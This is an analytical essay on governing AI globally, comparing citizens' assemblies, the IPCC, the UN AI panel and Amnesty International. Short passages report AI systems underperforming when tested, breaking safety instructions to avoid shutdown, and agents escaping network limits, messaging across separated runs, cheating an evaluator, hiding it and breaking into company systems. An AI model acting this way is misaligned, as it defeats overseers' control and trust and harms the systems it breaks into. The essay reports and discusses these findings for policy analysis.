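The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis avoided campaigns by choosing members by lottery. They first picked 100 points on the world map at random, using NASA data on population density to make densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near those points recruited 675 willing people, and a second draw selected one person for each point so that the group matched the world's population in sex, age, education and opinion on climate change. About 70 of the 100 earned $10 a day or less, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations.

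The Global Assembly's 100 members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, in at least 13 languages, and 64 per cent of them needed a translator. Ninety-eight stayed to the end, according to the assembly's facilitation guide. Each member received $600, or $60,000 in total, but the full cost was certainly much higher, because a team of more than 50 people supported the sessions and local organisations supplied translators, equipment and internet connections.

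*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough account. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but many of the findings are unflattering. The second draw was often less random than the first. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, yet several members described their recruiter as a friend or had worked with them before. Recruiters turned to people they knew because of the pandemic and because approaching strangers is dangerous in some cities. These people were probably better connected and more sympathetic to campaigning organisations than their neighbours.

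Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach a translator and an internet connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Translators reduced long stories to a sentence, and English speakers seemed to dominate. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers and each other as classmates, so they learned a lot but argued less than the organisers had hoped.

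A committee of experts chose the question, how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way", and advised on the witnesses. It gave little room to the idea that rich economies should stop growing, and the evaluators found no mention of that idea in the discussions they analysed. They found no climate denial either, although 32 of the 100 members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis. The evidence may have persuaded those members, or they may have kept quiet in what felt like a classroom. Either way, the experts had a large influence, and they would have more on AI, where experts disagree much more about the size of the danger.

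On 1 November members read out a draft of their declaration at the Glasgow climate summit, calling on governments and people to keep warming to 1.5°C. They ratified the final text on 18 December, five weeks after the summit ended. The UN's Secretary-General and the summit's president had praised the assembly, but Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. One organiser told them that the team had assumed from the start that institutions would ignore the result. No government had commissioned the assembly, its organisers knew more about running assemblies than about climate diplomacy, and its broad question produced statements too general to put into a treaty. In the evaluators' survey, however, 97 per cent of the members who responded called the experience valuable, and some members became activists at home.

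### What 100 people can stand for

If 100 seats represent 8.2 billion people, each seat stands for 82 million. India would get 18 seats, China 17 and the United States 4. A country of 5 million people, such as New Zealand, would be entitled to

5 million / 82 million ≈ 0.06

of a seat, so in a lottery it would have a member in about one assembly out of 16. The draw in 2021 came out close to these proportions, with 18 seats each for India and China and 5 for the United States. It missed Haiti, the Bahamas and all the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most. The organisers hope one day to draw 1,000 points, and even then a country of 5 million would have slightly less than an even chance of a seat.

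A vote among 100 people is also an imprecise measure of world opinion. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p vote yes, the usual margin of error (the one that covers 95 samples out of 100) is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points. If half the members voted for a pause in AI development, the share of the world's people who would vote the same way after the same sessions might be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, so a result of 55 to 45 doesn't establish which side has the majority. Halving the margin takes four times as many members. For the 34,035 people who voted for ICANN's directors, the formula gives a margin of half a percentage point, but it doesn't apply to them because they had selected themselves or their employers had recruited them.

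### Food and climate in 2026

The second global assembly reported much larger majorities. Its 105 members, from 60 countries and territories, met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026. The lottery that chose them slightly favoured regions under threat from climate change, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). The Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* describes their task as deciding whether and how people should produce, share and eat food differently, to feed everyone while dealing with climate change. The assembly's organisers had earlier planned to start on AI at about this time.

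The members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 per cent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) by Rich Wilson, one of the organisers. They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods rather than output. They also called for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming, and refused to put the burden on shoppers. These demands are more specific than the 2021 declaration, and a farm ministry could act on the one about subsidies.

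With 105 members, a result of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance in the draw can hardly explain such majorities, but the sessions themselves might. Support for the position on forests and livestock rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly. Wilson takes this as proof that people reach that position by themselves when they have time and evidence, but it proves only that these members changed their minds after hearing this evidence. Nobody ran a second group with different experts, which might have moved less or in another direction.

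The assembly had a closer link to government than its predecessor, because its organisers were working with Brazil's presidency of the UN climate talks. But Brazil had hosted its summit in November 2025, two months before the members first met. The organisers presented the recommendations at London Climate Action Week in the summer of 2026. No government seems to have formally responded to them. The next summit, in Turkey, ended in November 2026 with little action on food (Gustin, 2026, *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems*).

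### When legislators listened: Ireland and France

Supporters of citizens' assemblies usually cite Ireland. Its parliament set up a convention of 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013 the convention voted by 79 per cent to allow same-sex marriage, and in 2015 voters approved it by 62 per cent. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that parliament replace the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent of its members favoured access regardless of the reason. The following year 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban. But on the day of the marriage vote, voters also rejected, by nearly three to one, the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents, which the convention had backed only narrowly.

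France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and met in 2019 and 2020. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The convention made 149, and people still disagree about how many he accepted. Macron said he would take up all but three, or 98 per cent. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10 per cent that the government had adopted without weakening them. Both counts can be right, because the government adopted most proposals in a weaker form. For instance, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

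The quality of the deliberation probably explains little of the difference. The Irish assemblies had one large question to settle on marriage and one on abortion. Any constitutional change required a referendum, so politicians who feared the issue could leave the decision to voters, and public opinion was already moving toward change. The French proposals covered everything from advertising to home insulation, industries wanted most of them weakened, and the public never voted on them. The global assemblies didn't even have a promise like the one the French president had made. A minister who ignored them would lose no votes at home, since almost none of those voters had taken part or heard of them.

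### What elections and lotteries protect against

An open election protects the public against the organisers. ICANN had its own nominating committee, but members could add candidates to the ballot, which is how Auerbach and Müller-Maguhn got onto the board. As a director, Auerbach had the right to see ICANN's records and could enforce it in court. Nobody in the Global Assembly had a comparable right. The organisers appointed the experts, the experts chose the question, and a member who objected to the experts or the question could only complain or leave.

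A lottery protects against whoever can mobilise the most people. If nobody can volunteer for a seat, a ministry or company gains nothing by persuading 28,000 people to sign up in a week, and nobody gains by using AI to fake the sign-ups. This protection depends on how well the draw is carried out. For the Global Assembly in 2021, a computer chose the 100 places using code that anyone could inspect, but in some of those places the local recruiter then asked a friend to take part.

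## Scientific panels: the IPCC and the United Nations panel on AI

The experts who briefed the 2021 Global Assembly answered to its organisers, so a government that disliked the result could say that other experts would have advised the members differently. Governments would find it much harder to make this objection to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because they help write its conclusions. The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since February 2026, and the governments that created it deliberately gave themselves less say over its findings than they have over the IPCC's.

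### How the IPCC reaches its conclusions

The IPCC has 195 member governments. It assesses published research and does none of its own, and its assessment procedure ends with a negotiation.

1. Governments approve an outline of the report, and so decide which questions it will cover.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, picks the teams and tries to balance disciplines and regions. The IPCC does not pay the authors.
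3. The authors assess the published work. The 234 authors of the 2021 report on the physical science cited more than 14,000 publications. They express certainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the 2021 report drew about 78,000.
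5. Government delegates meet the lead authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They decide by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

Governments find it hard to disown a summary that their own delegates approved line by line, but they can still object to it. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate summit "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary by consensus two months before. Their objection did not change the findings, and other delegations kept citing them. A government can also leave the IPCC, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it would.

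Approval takes time. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years and adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. It also softens the wording, because every government has to be content. Suppose that each of the 195 governments has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The probability that nobody objects is

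0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14,

so delegates would have to renegotiate six sentences out of seven, although the average sentence would offend only two governments.

Something like this happened in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates went through a summary on how to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that they had deleted almost three-quarters of the text on his subject, including nearly all the examples, because no other version would satisfy everyone. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries by income. Stavins was defending his own work, and the deleted material stayed in the full report, but few ministers read that report. Both disputes were about what countries had done and owed rather than the physics of warming. That is a bad sign for an AI panel, which has to assess the conduct of a few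 companies and their host governments.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, provided the scientific basis for the UN climate convention of 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by roughly 60 per cent. Agreement on the facts made a treaty possible but gave nobody the power to make governments act on them.

### A panel that governments appoint but do not edit

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to an advisory body that spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a scientific basis. The panel's 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against,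 though two members are American, the same number as from China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, promised that the panel would let all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). That promise probably attracted many of the 117 states that voted in favour.

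Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the talks on the panel, the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel, and nearly everyone wanted to protect it from the technology companies. In the end, governments chose the panel's members but got no line-by-line approval of its text, or any other formal say over it. They also failed to agree on detailed rules, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the panel's procedures on evidence, disagreement and conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, governments decide these procedures.

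On 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. The members had met in person once, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Their main finding on safeguards is that hardly anyone outside the companies can check them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds above which they restrict a model. Government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel writes that without independent testing of the kind medicines and aircraft have to pass, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

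Testing is also getting harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their actual ability. There are no reliable methods yet for controlling highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory experiments AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

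The panel also warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because they need evidence to make good decisions but may get it only when it is too late to act. The panel does not say how long they should wait. More research would not fully answer that question, because the answer depends on how much worse it would be to act too late than too early. The panel also cannot yet reach conclusions on many questions. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect.

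### Limits on what the panel may say

The panel must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it sometimes prescribes policy anyway. It describes a platform for dialogue at the UN as a promising option. It also warns that banning all generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in schools and health care, a warning that a parliament debating such a ban would surely read as advice.

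The resolution also restricts the panel to non-military AI. This does more harm, because the United States and China are racing partly for military advantage, so the panel has to leave out one of the main reasons governments refuse to slow down.

The report went to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that more than 30 of its members would attend, and that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The Dialogue, where the Citizens' Track is looking for "docking points", is a forum for discussion. It cannot adopt binding rules, and governments had no obligation to respond to the findings. The panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account.

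Annual reports are more frequent than the IPCC's, but still slow compared with the pace of AI progress. According to the July report, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

The panel can also publish short briefs between its reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined a break-in by AI agents. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came out on 21 September, whereas an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would have appeared in about 2032.

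A briefing by the House of Lords Library, written before the break-in became public, stated that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. That statement now needs qualifying, though it may still be true of a lasting loss of control, since people did stop the agents. To publish quickly, the panel accepted less checking. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

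### Who checks the panel

Because governments do not edit the UN panel's reports, its members' other ties matter more. In July, a week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but outsiders cannot judge whether they matter without published declarations.

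Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Excluding such people would be a mistake too, because many of the people who know how companies train their best models work for those companies. Before governments set up the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing up to three experts with ties to industry in each working group and giving companies and civil society separate advisory councils outside the panel. This would have let the panel use the companies' knowledge while limiting how many people with a stake in its findings helped write them.

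A harder problem to fix is that the panel relies heavily on benchmark scores and other evidence from companies, or from organisations close to them, while objecting to companies testing their own models. Tucker and colleagues also criticise it for playing down disagreement. The resolution calls for the panel to record where scientists disagree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" with a disclaimer that no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points members rejected, or why.

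The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a public database, while an IPCC standing committee reviews them confidentially. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations, set up a committee that can exclude members from particular topics, and pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not opposed to the idea. Publishing declarations would cost almost nothing, and the panel has little reason not to do so when it criticises companies for withholding information.

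### The International AI Safety Report

Governments already had another scientific assessment to consult. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but according to the report, the experts had full discretion over the content. It covers only general-purpose AI and makes no specific policy recommendations.

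The International AI Safety Report records disagreement among experts instead of negotiating compromise wording. The 2025 edition, for example, states that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. This is more informative than a compromise sentence, though it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The drawback of bypassing governments is that they have little stake in the result. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and it didn't have to dispute any of the text to withdraw its support.

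In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues doubted that one body could be both rigorous and widely accepted. The UN can let every country take part, but its politics slow the work and can dilute it. A small independent group can work faster, but countries with no part in it have less reason to believe the result. They therefore proposed a broad assessment under the UN alongside a narrower independent report on advanced AI, which is roughly what now exists.

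The division works best if the two bodies can check each other, but so far they overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites the report on the evidence dilemma and to support its own complaint about companies' control of safety testing. Campaigners who present the two as independent confirmation are therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

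Both bodies also depend on what others publish. In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory that would gather facts itself. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents, a register of the most important systems, and figures on spending and use, and publish a yearly report on the state of AI. Governments would remain responsible for regulation. The observatory would address the shortage of outside information more directly than another literature review. One good reason for it, given in the UN panel's September brief, is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. But the observatory would need laws that make companies report, since the firms with the worst incidents have the most reason to keep quiet.

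### When the experts disagree

The panel's brief reports that some experts find human extinction from AI plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. Katja Grace and colleagues also found wide disagreement when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and publishing papers on AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

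In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared the predictions of specialists with those of forecasters who had good records on other questions. The typical specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the typical forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely narrowed the gap. This is some evidence that debate does not make experts agree, but the figures are poor evidence about today's danger because both groups answered before the recent growth in AI's abilities.

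Even the lower figure is alarming. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction means 31 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance means 246 million. Gowers, a mathematician, joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That is right if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, but if a 5 per cent risk falls by a thousandth of its value, the figure is 410,000. Either would justify a good deal of research, but nobody can measure whether a research programme has changed the risk by so little, and such calculations can make almost any project look worthwhile.

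AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, holds that a focus on extinction is political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI is also political. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", whereas the panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions no humans. Salvaggio connects this to Bengio's concern with extinction, and argues that such warnings amount to free advertising for the companies. The criticism of the definition is fair, although the panel's report elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The advertising argument shows little about the danger, since a true warning can also help sales.

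Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the argument about responsibility more concretely in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery about the model. They add that liability law already gives governments grounds to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Liability suits a break-in, because the victims can sue. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, a difficulty the panel's brief mentions, and it can't work if nobody is left to sue. But the critics are right that no experiment can determine which danger a panel should examine first, and starting with welfare software instead of runaway agents would have been just as political.

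### What "science-based" could mean for a citizens' body

The cheapest course for a citizens' body would be to adopt an existing panel's findings and promise to repeat them even when they don't help the campaign. Anyone could then check its leaflets against the panel's reports for exaggeration. The body would have to adopt the text of the reports and not the publicity around them. The panel's press release for the September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", although the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. At the launch of the July report, Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high, which is a judgement about what people should accept rather than a scientific finding.

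Adoption works well for claims about, for example, who tests the models or what happened at Hugging Face. It does not resolve whether to pause AI development, because the UN panel may not prescribe policy or study military AI.

A citizens' body that ran its own panel could choose the questions, such as whether inspectors could detect a company secretly training a larger model. Members picked by lottery could draw up the list. But a panel that a campaign appoints and pays would face every objection made to the UN's panel, with more justification. To address these objections, several universities would have to choose the experts, who would publish their interests and release their findings before the campaign settled its demands. The panel would still be expensive, since the UN's needed 40 experts and a team of UN staff to produce a preliminary report. Running a panel makes more sense for a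 few narrow questions that nobody else is answering than for a general assessment.

When experts disagree about the size of the danger, it is most accurate to publish the range of their views. An average can mislead. If half the experts put the risk at 0.1 per cent and half at 20 per cent, the average is about 10 per cent, which none of them believes. A bare list of opinions can also mislead, as newspapers did for years by giving climate sceptics as much space as climate scientists. Readers need to know how many experts hold each view, how the organisers chose them and what evidence would change their minds.

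The range will not tell anyone what to do. In the earlier example, where restraint was worth 4, a successful race 6 and a disaster zero, a country preferred restraint only if it put the chance of disaster above one third. The typical answer in either group of the 2022 tournament was far lower. But people might reasonably value the end of humanity at minus 100 instead of zero. If q is the chance of disaster, racing is then worth

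6(1 − q) − 100q = 6 − 106q,

which falls below 4 once q is greater than 2/106, or about 1.9 per cent. The typical specialist's 3 per cent now favours restraint, while the typical forecaster's 0.38 per cent still favours racing. With a disaster at minus 600, both would favour restraint. Experts can supply estimates of q, but they have no special authority over how bad the disaster would be compared with losing the race, and that is something a citizens' assembly could decide.

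## Amnesty International: research by staff, pressure by members

Amnesty International combines research with lasting public pressure. Its staff investigate human rights abuses, and its members press governments to stop them. By contrast, the UN's scientific panel has no members to act on its evidence, and the global assemblies dispersed when their sessions ended. Peter Benenson, a British lawyer, launched Amnesty on 28 May 1961 with an article in The Observer about people imprisoned for their beliefs. This founding appeal, which Amnesty International (1976) later reprinted, described a problem of collective action: newspaper readers felt disgust and impotence, but if their feelings "could be united into common action, something effective could be done".

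### Who investigates and who votes

As Amnesty International described its method in the 1960s, staff put the facts of an arrest on a case sheet and sent it to a local group. Each group adopted three prisoners, usually one from the West, one from the communist countries and one from the third world. Members appealed to the governments concerned and raised money for the prisoners' families.

Amnesty's letter-writing groups dealt with the free-rider problem about as well as a worldwide movement can. They were small enough for members to notice who wrote letters, and each letter cost little more than a stamp and might help a person whose name the writer knew. Choosing prisoners from all three blocs also made it harder to accuse Amnesty of taking sides. For decades Amnesty went further and barred members from working on cases in their own country. A citizens' body on AI could copy the balance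 between blocs but not that rule, because legislators listen mainly to people who can vote for them.

Amnesty International's current statute, the *Estatuto de Amnistía Internacional* (2024), keeps the division of labour. The central staff, called the International Secretariat, do the research. National branches, called sections, campaign, lobby and raise money. If a section wants to investigate abuses in its own country, the Secretariat supervises the work and checks its quality.

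Each section sends one voting representative to a yearly Global Assembly, which elects a board of nine, each from a different country. The board appoints the secretary general, who runs the Secretariat. The Assembly also approves a two-year programme of research priorities, so members influence what the staff investigate but do not vote on the findings. Amnesty considered allocating votes by numbers of members and activists (Amnesty International, 2017), but the statute that delegates adopted in August 2017 gave every section one vote, regardless of size. People in countries without a section can join through the Secretariat, and they have one vote for every 200,000 of them, up to four.

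Amnesty now counts more than 10 million people in over 150 countries and territories, according to Amnesty International UK's *Our current membership and supporter figures* (2026). Most of them do not pay. In Britain some 74,000 people were members or gave regularly to the section in April 2026, while 186,000 took action through its petitions. Worldwide, Amnesty International raised €370 million in 2023, and 1.7 million people gave an average of €13.30 a month. If they all gave every month, their donations came to

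1.7 million × €13.30 × 12 ≈ €271 million,

or nearly three-quarters of the total. No single one of these donors could bend a finding by threatening to leave, although a large number leaving together might.

Amnesty neither seeks nor accepts government money for human rights research. Amnesty International Canada applies the rule to campaigning as well, and vets businesses before taking their money. The rule allows government grants for other work, such as education. Amnesty had learned early in its history that undisclosed government help could damage it.

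### The British government's secret help

Benenson wrote in 1961 that Amnesty would have failed if it ever came under the control of one country, ideology or creed. Sellars's *Peter Benenson* uses British government files to show how close Amnesty came to this. Its members knew nothing about its relationship with the government. In 1963 the Foreign Office told its missions abroad to give Amnesty "discreet support", because open support would have damaged the campaign's credibility. Benenson meanwhile assured a minister that Amnesty did not want opponents of the South African government to use neighbouring British territories as a base. In January 1965 he visited Haiti disguised as a painter, with a visa the Foreign Office had helped him get.

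In 1966 Amnesty's relationship with the British government began to affect what it published. That July Selahuddin Rastgeldi, a doctor from the Swedish section, went to the British colony of Aden and gathered evidence that British interrogators were torturing detainees. Amnesty held back his report. Benenson accused the general secretary, Robert Swann, of suppressing it to please the Foreign Office. Eric Baker, another founder, said that Benenson and Swann had together offered the foreign secretary a delay in return for better procedures. The lord chancellor told the prime minister that Benenson simply did not want to hurt a Labour government. The delay is easiest to defend on Baker's account, since a private promise might have stopped the torture sooner than a public scandal. But members could not judge the bargain, because nobody had told them about it.

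The chairman of the Swedish section wrote to the prime minister in October, and Amnesty released his letter. Benenson then went to Aden himself and was appalled by what he saw. After Rastgeldi's report came out, the government sent a barrister to investigate. Amnesty International (1967) announced in its February bulletin that Britain would change its interrogation procedures.

In March 1967 newspapers printed letters that Polly Toynbee, a young volunteer, had brought back from Rhodesia, where Amnesty was supporting the families of detainees. She remembered drawing £200 at a time from the bank with nobody checking. The letters suggested that Amnesty had asked "Harry", meaning Harold Wilson's government, for money and had received it in January 1966. Amnesty denied knowing about the payments. Benenson admitted that the government had secretly provided money, but described it as a gift to the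 prisoners and their families. He had already told the lord chancellor in private that the government had asked the hotel and restaurant owner Charles Forte to donate £10,000, and had hinted that Forte might receive an honour in return. Benenson decided to sell some of his investments to repay the money.

Benenson resigned as president, alleging that the secret services had infiltrated the London office. He also demanded the resignation of Amnesty's chairman, Seán MacBride, because the CIA had covertly funded the International Commission of Jurists, which MacBride also ran. At a conference in Denmark that month, MacBride criticised Benenson's "erratic actions", and Baker took over as caretaker.

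Nothing in Sellars's account suggests that the £10,000 influenced Amnesty's findings. The delay over Aden was the more serious failure, and a ban on government money would not have prevented it, because it arose from the founder's friendships and years of small favours. The Swedish section did much to limit the damage. It had its own members and investigator, and no reason to protect a British government. An AI body with headquarters in London or San Francisco, and friends in the companies nearby, would need people elsewhere who could publish without its permission. Amnesty's present statute makes such independent publication difficult, because it centralises research and lets the board suspend a section to protect the movement's reputation.

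### The press release on Ukraine

Central control failed in a different way in 2022. On 4 August, after publishing more than two dozen items on Russian violations in Ukraine, Amnesty issued a press release accusing Ukrainian forces of breaking the laws of war by operating from homes, schools and hospitals. President Zelensky criticised it sharply, and some Amnesty offices received death threats. The director of Amnesty Ukraine resigned within days. Ukrainska Pravda's *Another head of Amnesty resigns due to disagreement with the report* (2022) reports that Per Wästberg, a co-founder of the Swedish section and a member for almost sixty years, did too. Russia's ambassador to the UN cited the findings to justify Russia's military use of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to the Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues*.

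Amnesty asked five specialists in the laws of war to review the release. Gillard, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*, judged the basic facts reasonably well supported. Researchers had documented at least 42 cases, in 19 towns and villages, of soldiers operating near civilians. But the law requires a defending army to keep away from civilians only "to the maximum extent feasible", and Amnesty had no information from the Ukrainian army about why its soldiers were there. Amnesty therefore had grounds to say only that Ukraine might have broken the law, but it concluded that Ukraine had.

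In the release, Amnesty also described a "pattern" and noted that the army had used 22 of the 29 schools its researchers visited. The reviewers presumed that the researchers had gone to those schools because Russia had struck nearby, so soldiers were more likely to be there than in an ordinary school.

Some staff had raised much the same doubts before publication. Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023), which its board issued, explains why they had so little effect. Several reviewers commented on the draft without knowing what earlier ones had objected to. Amnesty Ukraine did not see the text until 22 July, when it was almost final. The defence ministry got five working days to reply. The format allowed only 1,700 words, so adding a qualification meant cutting something else. Other sections received the release two days before publication, and headquarters then advised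 them against giving interviews, although journalists and members were demanding answers.

Amnesty's Finnish section lost about 400 of its 40,000 donors, or 1 per cent, though some new donors joined. Its director told Babel this was the largest loss in his 32 years there. The financial loss was small for what he called a "huge communication blunder" in Espreso's *Finland's Amnesty International loses about 400 donors over report*. Amnesty probably lost more trust by the way it responded. It first apologised for the pain caused but stood by the findings. The reviewers finished in early February 2023, but Amnesty "sat for months" on their report, according to a New York Times article quoted in Articles of War's *The Expert Panel’s Review of Amnesty International’s Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (2023).

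Gillard and colleagues also defended Amnesty's right to criticise a country under attack, and called the outcry against any such criticism legally and morally unjustified. Some supporters left because the finding was unwelcome and others because Amnesty had overstated it, but the donor figures don't show how many left for each reason. An organisation that never loses a member over a finding is probably avoiding some findings, but it needs to claim no more than it can prove when a finding will anger its supporters. An AI body could easily overstate its evidence as Amnesty did. For example, satellite images might show a data centre running at full power, but not whether the company was training a forbidden model.

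### Does publicity change what governments do?

Political scientists call Amnesty's method "naming and shaming". Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical study of it, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She drew on more than 13,000 Amnesty press releases and background reports, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She compared these with two scales, one for political terror, such as murder and torture, and one for violations of political rights, such as rigged elections.

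After criticism, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections or passing laws. They rarely stopped the terror, and some increased it. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police or militias, while others hold the election that foreigners demand and then beat up the opposition to avoid losing. If AI policy works similarly, campaigners will find it easier to get a law on dangerous models passed than to get a government to enforce it.

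The effect of criticism is hard to separate from the reasons for it. Suppose terror in some country stands at 5 on Hafner-Burton's 0-to-8 scale, and would rise to 7 if nobody objected but only to 6 if Amnesty did. Amnesty's criticism would have helped, but a researcher would see a critical report followed by more terror. Hafner-Burton tried to allow for this by modelling how organisations choose their targets. Severity explains only part of their choice. Of the 11 countries with the worst terror score in 2000, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included Britain and the United States.

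Later studies disagree with each other. Zhou, Kiyani and Crabtree (2024), in *New Evidence that Naming and Shaming Influences State Human Rights Practices*, measured criticism by automatic text analysis of human rights reports. They found no apparent effect of Amnesty's criticism, while criticism from the US State Department was associated with better practices. The likeliest reason for the difference is that the US government can withhold aid or arms. An earlier study by Amanda Murdie and David Davis, described in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, used Reuters reports on more than 400 human rights organisations and covered about 130 states. It found that criticism by these organisations improved practices under certain conditions, chiefly when local organisations were active in the country or when other governments and groups added their own pressure.

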